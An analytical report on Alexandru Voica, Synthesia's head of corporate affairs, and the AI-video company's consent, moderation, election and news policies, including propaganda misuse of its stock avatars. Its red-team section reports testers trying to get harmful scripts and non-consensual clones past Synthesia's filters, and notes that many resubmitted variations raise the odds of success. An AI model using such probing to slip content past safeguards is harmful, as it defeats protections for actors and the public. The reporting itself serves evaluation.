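# Alexandru Voica and Synthesia's public positions on AI policy

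## Voica's job, career and channels

Alexandru Voica is head of corporate affairs and policy at Synthesia, a London company that sells software for making videos in which AI-generated people speak to the camera. He talks to journalists for the company, runs its public policy work and independently writes Computerspeak, a newsletter about AI. Synthesia's business makes his position in AI policy debates awkward, because the technique that creates a presenter for a bank's training course can also make a real person appear to say things they never said. Voica broadly argues that a company can sell this technology and prevent such misuse if it checks consent and scripts before making a video.

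### What Synthesia sells, and to whom

Victor Riparbelli, now chief executive, founded Synthesia in 2017 with Steffen Tjerrild, now chief operating officer, and two professors, Matt Niessner and Lourdes Agapito. Voica (2026), in *Synthesia partners with Allied For Startups to strengthen Europe's innovation ecosystem*, wrote that Synthesia had more than 65,000 corporate customers, including over 90% of the Fortune 100, and was valued at $4 billion after a $200 million funding round. The customer figures are the company's own and include any firm that uses the product, even if only one department does.

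A Synthesia customer picks a presenter, types a script and gets back a video of the presenter reading it. The software turns the text into speech and moves the presenter's lips, eyelids and eyebrows to match. In GZERO Media (2024), a reporter described doing this with their own face. The reporter spent ten minutes at a kitchen table filming a set script, and Synthesia delivered the likeness a day later. After that, each new video took minutes. Plans started at $22 a month, a fuller plan was $67, and large organisations negotiated their prices. For another $1,000 a year, a customer could film in a partner studio and get a more expressive version, whose face and voice match the emotion the software infers from the script. The reporter found the home-made version "nearly right" and a little eerie.

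People on all sides of this debate use the terms "synthetic media" and "deepfake" loosely. In this report, synthetic media means images, audio or video made or altered with AI, such as an ordinary onboarding video with an AI presenter. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, such as a fabricated clip of a minister resigning.

Synthesia offers two kinds of presenter. Stock avatars are based on paid actors, and any customer can use them. A warehouse firm, for example, might choose one of the 240 or so available to read out its safety rules. A custom avatar is an AI likeness of a particular person, which Synthesia makes after checking that person's identity and consent. The GZERO reporter and Voica each have one. Voica's avatar presented a YouTube video that Computerspeak promoted on the social network Bluesky in February 2025.

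Taken literally, the definition of a deepfake catches some custom avatars too. The reporter typed those sentences but never spoke them, and the video shows the reporter speaking. Nobody was wronged, because the person in the picture wrote the words and agreed to the likeness. Voica's own phrasing leaves room for this. In October 2024, at the TEDAI conference in Vienna, he told January Barnes, founder of the media company ParlayMe, that some competitors' tools let people make "nonconsensual deepfakes", and the adjective carries the complaint. (Maddyness republished the interview, which is the fullest account Voica has given of his career and outlook.)

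An enterprise account is a contract with an organisation that Synthesia has vetted. A broadcaster would need an enterprise account to make news videos. Voica compared the arrangement to the licence, insurance and seat belts that go with driving a car, and said of such customers, "We know who you are." That is true of only some of the platform's users. Voica told GZERO Media that the company focuses almost exclusively on business use, and three months later he told Barnes that it had over a million users. Someone who subscribes for $22 a month has not gone through the same onboarding as a bank with a negotiated contract.

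Voica describes Synthesia's typical users as office workers and small businesses who could never spend $50,000 on a film. If the company went bankrupt tomorrow, he told Barnes, most of them would go back to making text-based PDFs and PowerPoint slides. He draws on this description when he argues about policy. "We're not a marketplace of ideas," he told GZERO Media, meaning that a supplier of workplace software can set strict rules without first settling what counts as misinformation, a claim that would be much harder for a social network to make.

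This description fits Synthesia's present business, but it has not always been accurate and may not remain so. *Synthesia's Victor Riparbelli On AI Video, Fringe Ideas, And Startup Lies* (Konrad, 2026) reports that Riparbelli, the chief executive, and the other founders first expected to make AI videos for Hollywood and online creators. Asked about the next five years in *Victor Riparbelli*, an interview on the website of the venture capital firm GV, he predicted that most of what customers make will be interactive, such as customer-support agents and a product that interviews job candidates. Voica told Barnes that Synthesia wants to be "the face of AI", the familiar figure through which people deal with software agents. If the company succeeds, arguments that rely on its making modest training videos will need to be revised.

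### From engineering to corporate affairs

A corporate affairs team mainly handles a company's relations with journalists, officials and the groups that lobby them. At Synthesia, Voica reports directly to the chief executive and covers media relations, public policy and events. To support this work, Synthesia's job advertisement *Corporate Affairs Manager* sought a "communications and policy professional" in London who would report to the head of corporate affairs. In a typical piece of policy work, Synthesia formed a partnership with Allied For Startups, a network of startup associations, to promote AI uptake, public procurement, skills and less fragmented regulation in Europe.

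Combining press and policy in one job is sensible for a company of Synthesia's size. It also matters when weighing what Voica says, because he wants lawmakers to think well of the same company rules he explains to reporters.

Voica came to the work from engineering. Growing up in Romania, he entered mathematics and physics competitions (with moderate success, by his own account) and became very good at English. He studied electronics and computer science, and took a master's degree at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. Sifted, which covers European startups, gives the subject of the master's as computer science in a speaker biography, while Synthesia's author page gives it as virtual reality for enterprise applications.

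After a few years as an engineer, Voica saw a communications job at a semiconductor company and decided to try it for a year, reasoning that engineers can always find work. By October 2024 he had been in communications for 13 or 14 years, so he switched around 2010 or 2011. He described the employer to Barnes, without naming it, as a firm whose graphics processors went into Apple's phones and tablets. That fits Imagination Technologies, the British designer of the PowerVR graphics chips. Electronic Specifier's *Imagination Technologies* page also has a news item about a desktop computer bylined "Alexandru Voica, Imagination Technologies".

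Sifted adds four more employers: the chip designer Arm, the British online grocer Ocado, the Chinese games company NetEase, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It describes these jobs as "public affairs and engineering roles". Neither Sifted's biography nor Synthesia's gives the order of the jobs, his title at Meta or his starting date at Synthesia. Voica had the Synthesia job by 4 March 2024, the date of a policy post he signed for the company, and still had it in August 2026. The missing detail about Meta matters most, because Voica draws on his years there when he talks about what social media companies got wrong. It would help to know whether he took part in those decisions or observed them from the press office.

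Voica thinks his engineering background helps. He told Maddyness that people who see only what AI systems can do tend to exaggerate the good or the bad, whereas someone who knows how the systems work also knows their limits. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which he and his colleagues at the chip company expected to become a huge market for graphics processors. They then learned that a system can get from zero to 90% quickly and still struggle with the last 10%. He drew nearly the opposite lesson from ChatGPT, saying that the underlying research had sat at Google for years until OpenAI put the engineering effort into a product. The two stories support caution about forecasts that are too low as well as too high, since people who understood the hardware expected too much of self-driving cars and people who already had the theory behind ChatGPT did too little with it.

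### The lesson from social media

Voica's time at Meta is the part of his past most relevant to AI policy. He told Barnes that social media companies hoped connecting people would do more good than harm, and that at first it did, because most people are good. But he said the companies "rushed to achieve the positive" and to some extent neglected the negative, or did not foresee it. He argued that AI companies should therefore look for risks earlier, put checks in place and not release a technology merely because they can.

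Few people would object to that, but the "or" joins two different problems, and Voica does not choose between them. A company that failed to foresee a harm needs more testing, more outside advice and more time before release. If it saw the harm and neglected it, more testing would only have confirmed what its managers already knew, so it needs different incentives.

Voica argued that a company that starts with ethical rules adapts more easily when regulation arrives and wins the trust of business customers, so restraint becomes "almost like a business advantage". This is believable for Synthesia, because a bank buying training videos does not want its supplier in the news for fake celebrity endorsements, and Synthesia earns its money from subscriptions, not from advertising revenue that rises when people get angry. The argument is weaker for a company whose customers want content that such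 rules would forbid. Voica himself said that some rivals lack content moderation, which suggests that a business can get by without it, at least for a while.

Voica told Barnes that Synthesia had replaced the traditional way of making videos and was now working to do the same for distribution, so that customers would no longer upload their AI videos to YouTube or TikTok. A company that both makes and distributes videos takes on some of the problems that Meta had. Synthesia may well keep its distribution inside the workplace, where those problems are milder, but the further it expands beyond that, the more the lesson from social media applies to Synthesia itself.

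### Channels, and whose words they carry

Voica presents his views in signed posts on the company blog, at conferences, on social media and in interviews, most recently with the Romanian press. In *„Avem oportunitatea să dominăm”* ("We have the opportunity to dominate"), Sîrbu (2026) quoted him urging Europeans to be much more aggressive in building applications with AI. He also comments on AI news and policy in the newsletter Computerspeak. In early 2025 the newsletter also had a podcast, *Computerspeak by Alexandru Voica*, in which an AI-generated voice read it out.

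Outside Synthesia, Voica advises MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi devoted to AI, and startups including FlowX.AI. He also co-chairs the security pillar of AI for Growth, an initiative supported by the consultancy Accenture and the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum. These roles sometimes overlap with his newsletter. In January 2025, an episode of his podcast featured GET, a model from researchers at MBZUAI and two American universities that predicts how genes behave in different human cells. The episode's description calls it "a leap forward" and does not mention that Voica works with MBZUAI. Readers of a personal newsletter would want to know about that connection, even if the praise is deserved.

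The newest channel is an interactive avatar in Synthesia's online newsroom that has Voica's face and voice and answers questions in live conversation. Voica (2026) announced it on 26 August in *Say Hello to Synthesia's New AI Press Officer*. A large language model supplies the answers, and reporters with specific questions should still send an email. The avatar's answers, including any about responsible AI, are not Voica's own statements, even though a recording would appear to show him making them. They are attributable to Synthesia, which built the system and put it in the newsroom, but they are weaker evidence than a written policy because the model may word its answers differently the next time.

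More ordinary cases also need careful attribution. The Allied For Startups announcement has Voica's name at the top, but its quotation about "European values" comes from Alessandra Venier, a corporate affairs manager. Ciarallo signed *Synthesia accelerates global expansion as enterprise contracts triple* as head of communications for the United States. Riparbelli, the chief executive, also gives interviews, and he can change the company's direction in a way that a head of policy cannot. Statements in Voica's newsletter are therefore Voica's own commitments, unsigned rules on the website are Synthesia's, and Riparbelli's predictions show where he wants the company to go. These sources often agree, but where they differ, it would be a mistake to quote one as if it were another.

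Voica is a good source on Synthesia's position. He has the authority to state it, journalists record what he says, and a later contradiction would embarrass the company. He is also precise. When Barnes suggested that Synthesia allowed no political content or news, Voica clarified that it allowed both under certain conditions, even though the mistake made the company look good.

Voica is a much weaker source on Synthesia's conduct, whether or not he is honest. Establishing how often hateful scripts get past the company's rule against hate speech takes testing, complaints or internal records. The GZERO reporter tested how the avatar looked and sounded but reported no attempt to get a forbidden script past the filters, so the article describes the content rules but not how well they held. Voica's first-hand knowledge is also limited. He told Barnes that Synthesia had believed in controls "from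 the very beginning of the company", seven years earlier, but he was not one of the founders and came from larger companies, so he probably learned that history from colleagues.

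## The case for consent and for checking videos before they are made

Voica's case for Synthesia's rules is roughly that most harm from synthetic media comes from copying people without their consent, so a company that checks identity and consent removes most of the danger. He argues that checking the script before the video is made prevents much of the remaining harm, because a social network tends to catch a bad video only after people have shared it. He also argues that an AI maker owes the public these checks because AI gives users more ability and speed than a word processor does, and that a supplier of business software can be strict because it has no duty to carry every opinion. These arguments are not equally strong, and the argument from consent is weakest when applied to the people whose faces Synthesia licenses.

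### Consent to a face and consent to a script

In Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024), Voica wrote that the founders decided on day one never to clone anyone without consent. Under this rule, a sales manager can make a custom avatar of herself but cannot make one of the finance minister from an uploaded clip. Voica called non-consensual deepfakes "the biggest source of harmful synthetic media" and concluded that a consent check is an effective barrier to misuse of the platform. He had already complained about other companies' apps in a Fortune article, *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent* (2024).

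Voica's claim about the biggest source of harm is plausible, since sexual deepfakes and fake celebrity endorsements both need a real person's likeness, but he gave no figures for it. His conclusion is weaker, because even if cloning causes most of the harm across all AI tools, it may not cause most of the harm on a platform that has blocked it. Someone who cannot clone a minister can still have a stock avatar read a fake news bulletin. The actor behind that avatar agreed to the use of their likeness but was not asked about the bulletin.

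In 2024, several actors told the Guardian what it was like to find their faces in propaganda for authoritarian governments. According to Futurism, Mark Torres, a creative director in London, said he had never "felt so violated and vulnerable" and feared people would think he was involved in a coup. The actor Dan Dewhirst said that he might have lost clients and that the episode had damaged his mental health.

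Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political* reports that Dewhirst took his worries about the 2021 contract to his agent, his union and lawyers, and that Synthesia assured him it would not allow illegal or unsavoury uses of his avatar. His consent was about as informed as anyone could expect, but it depended on a promise that the company failed to keep. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* records that he later called for "cast iron safeguards" across the industry.

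An unnamed Synthesia spokesperson told the Guardian that the company explains its terms, technology and safeguards to actors at the start, and that its systems "may not be perfect". Voica gave a more specific answer under his own name in April 2025, in an AFP report that The Star published as *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025). The report covered Connor Yeates, a British actor who had licensed his likeness to Synthesia for three years for €4,600, and whose likeness was then used to promote Burkina Faso's military ruler. Voica said that a few videos had slipped through three years earlier, "partly because there was a gap in our enforcement" for material that was accurate but polarising, or that contained exaggerated claims or propaganda. His answer is better than the spokesperson's because it identifies a failure that the company could fix. By pointing to enforcement, he also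 conceded that the failure had nothing to do with identity checks, which could not have helped Yeates.

*Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, 2025), published a month before that report, describes what the company offers its actors. They license their likeness for three years for a flat fee. They can opt out at any time, and Synthesia then deletes the avatar so that customers cannot use it in new videos. Customers may not use stock avatars in paid social media ads. The company also created a $1 million pool of its own shares for selected actors whose avatars had been popular with customers or had appeared in its marketing.

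Other contracts in the AFP report look worse. Adam Coy, an actor in New York, sold the company MCM a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000, and the contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. The double of Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, recommended lemon balm tea for weight loss in several videos, and Lee said his contract prevented him from getting them taken down. Synthesia's ban on paid advertising would cover some of these uses.

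But an opt-out applies only to new videos and does not remove files that customers have already downloaded. The share options go to actors whose faces are popular, whether or not propagandists have misused them. Synthesia could let actors approve every script, but that would probably ruin the product, since customers pay to make videos without having to contact the presenter. The actors therefore depend on the company's script checks much more than on its consent rule.

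### Stopping a video before it exists

Synthesia checks a customer's script before making the video. According to its help pages, automated filters compare the script with the company's rules, and human moderators handle the cases that need judgement. If the script fails, the video isn't made, and the customer gets a reason and can ask for a second review.

Nobody can copy or repost a video that was blocked before it was made, whereas a social network that deletes a video has no control over the copies people have saved. In *Why we're partnering with Cinder*, a June 2026 post about a supplier of moderation tools, Voica argued that the industry's current choices about where to place moderation will shape AI video for years.

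The drawback of checking videos before they are made is that the moderator sees the script and the customer's account but not the audience. A script that reads "The office is closed tomorrow, please stay at home" would be a routine notice from an employer but sabotage from someone posing as the employer. A social network can at least see where a video spreads and what viewers report. Customers can also cut or recaption a harmless video after downloading it. Checks at creation reduce the work left for other platforms, but those platforms still need their own checks.

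Mistakes are also harder for outsiders to see, because only the customer knows when Synthesia refuses a script, whereas an author's followers may notice when a social network deletes a post. Appeals and published figures are therefore more important for Synthesia than one might expect from its argument about prevention. By August 2024 the company had introduced an appeals process, and it now publishes an annual report called Futuresafe.

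### What outside testers found

In a red-team test, testers try to make a system do what its rules forbid. Synthesia had run these tests internally, and in summer 2024 it brought in outsiders for the first time. Two experts from Risky Business Solutions spent a month on the test. One had been an analyst at the US National Security Agency, and the other had worked on influence operations for the US Air Force.

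In Synthesia's August 2024 post, Voica said the system stopped every attempt to make polarising, news-like political videos or to promote dubious cryptocurrencies. The company banned accounts that tried to make bullying and harassment videos, and it gave no refunds for harmful content. One video with COVID-19 misinformation got through because a human moderator approved it by mistake after the automated filter had correctly flagged it. Synthesia asked the testers to try the same area again, and no more harmful videos got through.

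The testers also found two refusals whose explanations could confuse an honest customer. In the example Voica described, Synthesia rejected a factually accurate video about current affairs and cited its misinformation policy. The video had broken a clause in that policy on who may use stock avatars for news. Voica accepted that the rejection message should have explained this.

Voica deserves credit for publishing the miss and the confusing refusals. He did not say how many attempts the testers made, how those attempts were divided among categories, or how many legitimate videos the system refused. One miss in 20 attempts would be evidence of a much less reliable system than one miss in 2,000.

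Synthesia's head of security, Martin Tschammer, wrote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a second test that October with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises evaluations of AI systems. Humane Intelligence chose 30 testers from about 500 participants in an earlier round. The testers made over 40 attempts to create avatars, and Synthesia blocked every one that lacked consent, including attempted clones of celebrities and politicians. They also made over 75 attempts to create harmful videos, to test six policies, including those on hate, fraud and medical advice. One attempt succeeded, producing a video with potentially confusing information about sunlight and cancer.

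The perfect score on consent is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 40 attempts were illicit and equally likely to succeed, a system that let through 7% of such attempts would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The number of illicit attempts may be much lower, because each tester first made a legitimate avatar of themselves and Tschammer did not say whether the 40 include those. If only ten were illicit, a system that let through 26% would get a perfect score about as often.

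The result for scripts shows why penalties matter. If one attempt in 75 succeeds, someone who can make 50 independent attempts has roughly an even chance of getting at least one video through. Bans and lost fees make it harder to complete 50 attempts. Voica similarly wrote that submitting dozens of variations would be costly and slow, but accepted that the company needed better defences against people who try this.

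Both known misses involved health claims. Two cases do not establish a pattern, though Voica also lists health among the difficult areas. In *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report*, he wrote that the outside assessments had affirmed the strength of the company's moderation. They support only the narrower claim that skilled testers working for a limited time usually failed to get past it. Synthesia also wrote both accounts of its own results.

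The Belgian public broadcaster RTBF ran a more independent check when it tried several video tools for an investigation into AI scams. Synthesia blocked non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and crypto investment scams, while several rivals produced all of them, according to The Next Web (2026).

### The cost of wrong refusals

These tests mainly measured how much forbidden material the system catches. Ordinary customers also care about precision, the share of flagged videos that break the rules. Voica discussed precision in Computerspeak in January 2025. It can be low even when a filter is good, because harmful videos are rare.

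In this invented example, customers submit 100,000 videos, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

The filter catches 95% of the harmful videos and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. But only 950 of the 2,930 videos it flags are harmful, a precision of about 32%. If Synthesia refused every flagged video, it would turn away 1,980 legitimate videos to stop 950 harmful ones.

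Human reviewers can release most of those 1,980 videos. But a reviewer who rightly overrules the filter two times out of three may get used to overruling it, and will sometimes release a video that the filter had correctly flagged. A moderator released the COVID-19 video through this kind of error, but Voica did not say why it happened.

Deterring bad actors lowers the filter's precision. If half the bad actors in the example give up and the filter performs as before, it catches 475 harmful videos and still wrongly flags 1,980 harmless ones, so precision drops to about 19%. A red-team test cannot detect this drop, because the testers mostly submit material meant to break the rules. Measuring precision would require outsiders to re-examine a random sample of the real videos that Synthesia flags.

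Reviewing flags by hand takes people, and Voica wrote in August 2024 that Synthesia had dedicated 10% of its headcount to trust and safety. That is a serious commitment if those employees work on safety full time. He also wrote that the company had spread safety duties across its product and engineering teams, so the 10% is not a count of moderators. He did not say how the company counts an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. The figure also doesn't measure how often Synthesia's moderation makes mistakes.

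### Why a video tool might owe more than a word processor

In the Maddyness interview, Barnes raised the familiar objection that nobody holds Microsoft responsible for what people type in Word. Voica answered that people using Word, or making a video the traditional way, are limited by their own creative ability and by time. He said AI lets people make things they could not otherwise make, and make a lot of them quickly. He concluded that Synthesia has a responsibility to put some controls in place.

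This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't fully support his position. Photo-editing software also gives people new abilities, and mail-merge programs also let them work at scale, yet few people expect the makers of either to check every document first. Ability and scale come in degrees, and Voica did not say how much of either creates a duty to check.

He could have made a stronger argument by pointing to Synthesia's control over production. Synthesia receives every script and makes every video, so it can refuse a request before doing the work, which a company that sells software to run on the customer's own computer normally cannot do. People expect a print shop, which has similar control, to turn down some jobs. The customer who wrote the script still carries most of the blame for a harmful video.

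Synthesia now has less control. In a signed June post that set out a new framework, Voica explained that the company had developed most of its AI in-house six years earlier but now also offers video and image models from other developers (Synthesia, 2026). Those developers therefore handle some of the safeguards. Voica wrote that Synthesia, its customers and the model developers must share responsibility, and that the company does not aim to "outsource accountability to vendors".

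Sharing responsibility makes sense when several companies contribute to a video, but it also lets each of them blame the others. The new framework has three parts. "Review" means matching controls to risk, "report" means recording who made what and who is responsible for it, and "react" means correcting failures, including wrongful refusals. Synthesia now organises its rules around this framework instead of its earlier motto of consent, control and collaboration. Voica wrote that the change removes no earlier commitment. But in 2024 he had written that Synthesia would "never" clone someone without consent, and in 2026 he wrote that consent "remains important". The second wording is weaker, and customers could fairly ask whether the absolute rule also covers the outside models.

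### The disputed middle

Voica answers the objection that such rules restrict speech too much by saying that Synthesia is not "a marketplace of ideas." He told Barnes that there is content nearly everyone accepts, content nearly everyone rejects, such as hate speech, and a disputed middle. In that middle, a video about Bitcoin might teach viewers about it or sell them a fake coin, and an advertisement might promote a drug that works or fake pills.

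"We're not here to fact check," he said of these cases. Synthesia instead looks at who is speaking and whose face they are using. Someone making educational health videos might need an enterprise account and a custom avatar, while a promoter of gambling or pyramid schemes should "go somewhere else". This is sensible, because a company can verify a customer's identity more easily than a medical claim.

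Synthesia's moderators must still make judgements, however, such as whether a video teaches people about a disease or sells them a cure. Synthesia's rules also forbid misinformation, as Voica's interview with GZERO Media shows, and nobody can apply such a rule without some view of what is false. The accurate current affairs video shows how the two approaches can be confused, because Synthesia objected to who was presenting the news but told the customer that the problem was misinformation.

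These difficulties also came up in Synthesia's work with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Partnership's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* lists "challenging gray-area cases" among the things the company had to handle. In *The Partnership on AI publishes Synthesia's case study*, Voica (2024) presented the collection that includes this case study as showing how companies can effectively reduce the risks of synthetic media. Synthesia submitted the case study itself, so it is better evidence of how the company reasons than of how well its rules work.

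How much a refusal harms a customer depends on the alternatives. Voica told Barnes that people with restricted content could use a normal camera, though he also described most of his users as people who would otherwise be making PDFs. A small clinic that cannot get an enterprise account may have to make a leaflet instead. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than being shut out of a social network its patients use. For workplace videos, then, Voica is right that Synthesia can be stricter than Facebook.

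Voica told Barnes that restraint is almost a business advantage, but he has also acknowledged that the safeguards have cost Synthesia some business, according to the episode summary for *Alexandru Voica* (2025), from the podcast The Road to Accountable AI. The admission makes his case more believable, since a rule that never turned away a paying customer would probably not be stopping much.

### One strict company among lax ones

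A refusal prevents harm only if the customer gives up or ends up with a worse tool. RTBF's results suggest that a determined scammer doesn't have to do either. The Star reported that an AFP journalist also got an avatar on one of the laxer platforms to say outrageous things. The Risky Business testers saw platforms refund people who had tried to make harmful content.

Who benefits from Synthesia's rules therefore depends on what the abuser wants. The rules hardly protect a particular celebrity, because a scammer who needs that person's face can go to a rival that does not check consent. They do protect Synthesia's actors, but a propagandist who needs a believable newsreader can choose one from a rival's catalogue, which moves the harm to the rival's actors. The rules protect the public most against abusers who are lazy or short of money, and against any for whom rival tools work poorly.

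Voica seems to recognise the limits of acting alone, since he wrote in 2024 that Synthesia had called for laws against non-consensual deepfakes in the UK, Europe and beyond. In November 2026, actors including Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett were still urging the UK government to act on malicious deepfakes (Euronews, *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government*, 2026). A law could bind companies that have no commercial reason to copy Synthesia's rules, though British courts would have trouble enforcing it against an app run from overseas.

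## Elections, political videos and news

Synthesia wrote most of its current rules on politics and news after propagandists used its stock avatars to promote China, Burkina Faso's military rulers and Venezuela's government. Some of the scripts in these videos were not clearly false. The company responded by restricting who may make political and news videos and whose faces may appear in them, and Voica has defended this as a way to avoid deciding what is true.

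### The propaganda videos

In late 2022 the research company Graphika was tracking Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network of fake social media accounts, when it found two videos from an apparently invented outlet called "Wolf News". According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, its researchers first took the two presenters for paid actors. A reverse image search found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, and the researchers traced the presenters to Synthesia's catalogue. One video attacked the US government over gun violence, and the other urged China and the US to cooperate. The English was poor, and none of the videos Graphika identified got more than 300 views.

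In January 2023, clips of people who appeared to be Americans urging support for Burkina Faso's military rulers spread on WhatsApp, where the size of their audience can't be measured. Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture, said in VICE's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup in West Africa* (2023) that she would be surprised if anyone fell for them. But Ibrahima Maiga, who describes himself as a political scientist and had posted one of the clips on Facebook, told VICE that he hadn't known it was made with AI.

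The Venezuelan videos reached far more people. A YouTube channel called House of News Español used American-sounding avatars to dispute reports of the country's poverty. In February 2023, VICE found that one video had 270,000 views and another had over 100,000. State television then played the clips from tweets, which let its hosts avoid responsibility for the content. Adrián González, who runs a Venezuelan group that tracks fake news, told VICE that foreigners might notice the broken English, but most Venezuelans would not because they got Spanish subtitles. He suspected an organised strategy but could not attribute the videos to the government. According to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), President Nicolás Maduro mocked the suggestion, saying, "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence."

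Synthesia banned the users in all three cases, but announced the Venezuelan ban only after VICE had published its article. The episode was more embarrassing because the company said on its website that it did not tolerate political content and screened every video. In a promotional clip, it also had one of the avatars from the Burkina Faso videos tell viewers that spreading misinformation with the product was "impossible".

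Riparbelli, the chief executive, said that the Burkina Faso scripts contained no explicit language and that moderators needed a deep understanding of the context to judge them. When shown a Wolf News video, he said, "It's very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation", according to Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023).

Voica gave a similar explanation in 2024 to Kerry Tomlinson, a reporter for Ampere News, who quoted him in *Crooks are hijacking AI avatars to use for cybercrime* as saying that Synthesia "hadn't accounted for" people using factual content to polarise a country. Customers had previously been allowed to make news-like reports with stock avatars if the reports were factual. A Wolf News presenter's line about more than 600 mass shootings in the US that year could well have counted as factual. Voica's account is believable, but it is hard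 to reconcile with the website's ban on political content. Either the moderators did not apply that ban to scripts that looked like news, or the ban was narrower than it sounded.

### How the rules changed

On 4 March 2024, Voica set out Synthesia's plans for that year's elections in the company's *Preparing for the global elections cycle of 2024 and beyond* (2024). Customers could not use stock avatars to report on current events or to interfere with the democratic process. People with custom avatars could express political opinions if they followed the company's other rules. Voica also announced "a complete ban on the creation of news content for non-corporate customers" and promised further checks on people who signed up for the free plan or the two cheapest paid ones.

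Over the next seven months, Voica and a reporter who had interviewed him described the rules in several ways. The last row of this table gives the general policy in force in 2026.

| Date | Political videos | News videos |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Opinions allowed from custom avatars | None from "non-corporate customers"; no current events from stock avatars |
| July 2024 | Not mentioned | Only from news organisations with an enterprise subscription |
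| August 2024 | No opinions from stock avatars | None from non-enterprise accounts; no stock avatars for non-news organisations |
| October 2024 | Enterprise account and custom avatar required | Enterprise account and the customer's own avatar required |
| October 2026 | Custom avatars on certain plans; stock avatars with Synthesia's written consent | Same as for political videos |

Some of these differences may be loose wording. The July version is a paraphrase by the GZERO Media reporter, and Voica may have meant "enterprise" when he wrote "corporate" in March. But the distinction matters to customers, because a three-person company on the $22 plan is a corporate customer without an enterprise account. Synthesia's August post about its red-team test also has two versions of the political rule. One bars stock avatars from "opinion-type" political content, and the other bars them from all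 political content, which would include a neutral explanation of how to vote.

On 10 October, 26 days before the US presidential election, Voica (2024) announced in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* that only customers with both an enterprise account and a custom avatar could make political videos, "effective immediately". A campaign that had relied on the March rule and a cheaper plan would have had to negotiate a contract or stop making videos. Voica acknowledged that the change might be a significant shift for some users but did not explain why it could not have come earlier in the year.

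Synthesia's current general rules are in its *Acceptable Use Policy*. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured a copy in October 2026 that is dated February 2024. At least some of the text must be newer, because it cites the EU AI Act by a number the Act did not have until later. *Disagreeable Content*, an undated help page by Diaz-Gomes, gives more detailed rules. It limits political videos and current news to enterprise customers with custom avatars and does not mention the written exception for stock avatars.

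One clause of the general policy is oddly lenient because it forbids deceptive impersonation only in content made on non-enterprise plans. Other clauses still forbid fraud and violations of a person's publicity rights. Synthesia may have wanted to let companies stage training exercises, such as a mock call from a fake chief executive. But the policy separately exempts clearly labelled training, so Synthesia could extend the impersonation ban to enterprise plans and still allow such exercises.

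### Five requests

Suppose a candidate for a town council wants her own avatar to argue that the council should sell a car park. Under the March 2024 rules she needed only the avatar. She now also needs an enterprise account, and Synthesia will review her script. This adds little accountability, because Synthesia has already checked her identity and her face is in the video. The rule does help Synthesia find out who is behind a larger campaign. But a national party can afford a negotiated contract much more easily than an independent candidate, so the rule favours established politicians.

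If the candidate gives the same script to a stock avatar, Synthesia will refuse it unless the company has consented in writing. Voica defended this rule in the Maddyness interview by saying it is "only fair" for people to express political views through their own likeness. This is his best argument for the rule, since viewers might otherwise take a hired actor for a supporter. But the policy protects the actor less than this argument suggests, because the consent comes from Synthesia and the policy does not require anyone to ask the actor. Another clause lets enterprise customers use a stock avatar in ways likely to make viewers think the actor personally holds a stated opinion, and it includes political views among its examples. Political commentary still requires Synthesia's written consent, but an actor who objects to the car park sale would have to rely on their contract or opt out afterwards.

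The rules are hardest on small firms that want to share accurate news. For example, an accountancy firm might want to explain a tax change the government announced that morning. Diaz-Gomes's definition of news includes updates on "topics of public interest", so the firm would probably need an enterprise account and a custom avatar, even if its script were accurate. With both, it could make the video in 2026, but the July 2024 rules would have excluded it because it isn't a news organisation. Enterprise customers may use stock avatars for internal news, such as the arrival of a new colleague.

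A broadcaster with an enterprise account can make a news bulletin with a custom avatar of its presenter if the presenter consents, but it needs Synthesia's written permission to use a stock avatar. The August 2024 wording implied that broadcasters did not need this permission, because the clause Voica described barred only "non-news organizations" from using stock avatars for reporting.

In October 2025 the German government introduced an avatar of Wolfram Weimer, its minister of state for culture and media. The "Weimatar" can speak 100 languages, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its first video expressed a political opinion, criticising TikTok for addicting young people (TVB News, *Germany unveils an AI-generated "virtual minister"*, 2025). Under Synthesia's rules, a ministry could make this video with an enterprise account and Weimer's consent. Ministers often read out their staff's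 words, so it is a minor concern that Weimer's staff may well have written the avatar's. The greater danger is that citizens who get used to a synthetic minister speaking Chinese will find it harder to spot a forged one. A visible label would help, and Weimer welcomed the EU's new transparency duties for AI content in August 2026, according to the German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026).

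### Can Synthesia avoid judging the truth?

Voica's claim that Synthesia is "not here to fact check" looks strongest when applied to the propaganda cases. All three campaigns used stock avatars for news or political opinion, so moderators enforcing the present rules in 2022 could have stopped them without checking any facts. A filter can recognise that a script is about a president's economic record much more easily than it can recognise that the script is misleading. The rule also means that nobody has to decide whether a video contains misinformation, which Riparbelli found difficult with the Wolf News video.

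The drawback is that Synthesia refuses true statements along with false ones, as it did with the accurate current affairs video in the red-team test. A separate rule called "who may report news" would have made that refusal less confusing, but the customer still would not have gotten the video.

Voica's claim also covers only the first stage, in which a customer needs the right account and avatar. After that, the accuracy of the content matters. Diaz-Gomes lists content that no avatar may present, including news that "lacks factual accuracy and verification", conspiracy theories and denial of climate change. Stock avatars may present political history only if the content is accurate and easy to verify. If an approved candidate says that crime has doubled under the mayor, a moderator has to check the figure, trust the candidate or refuse the script.

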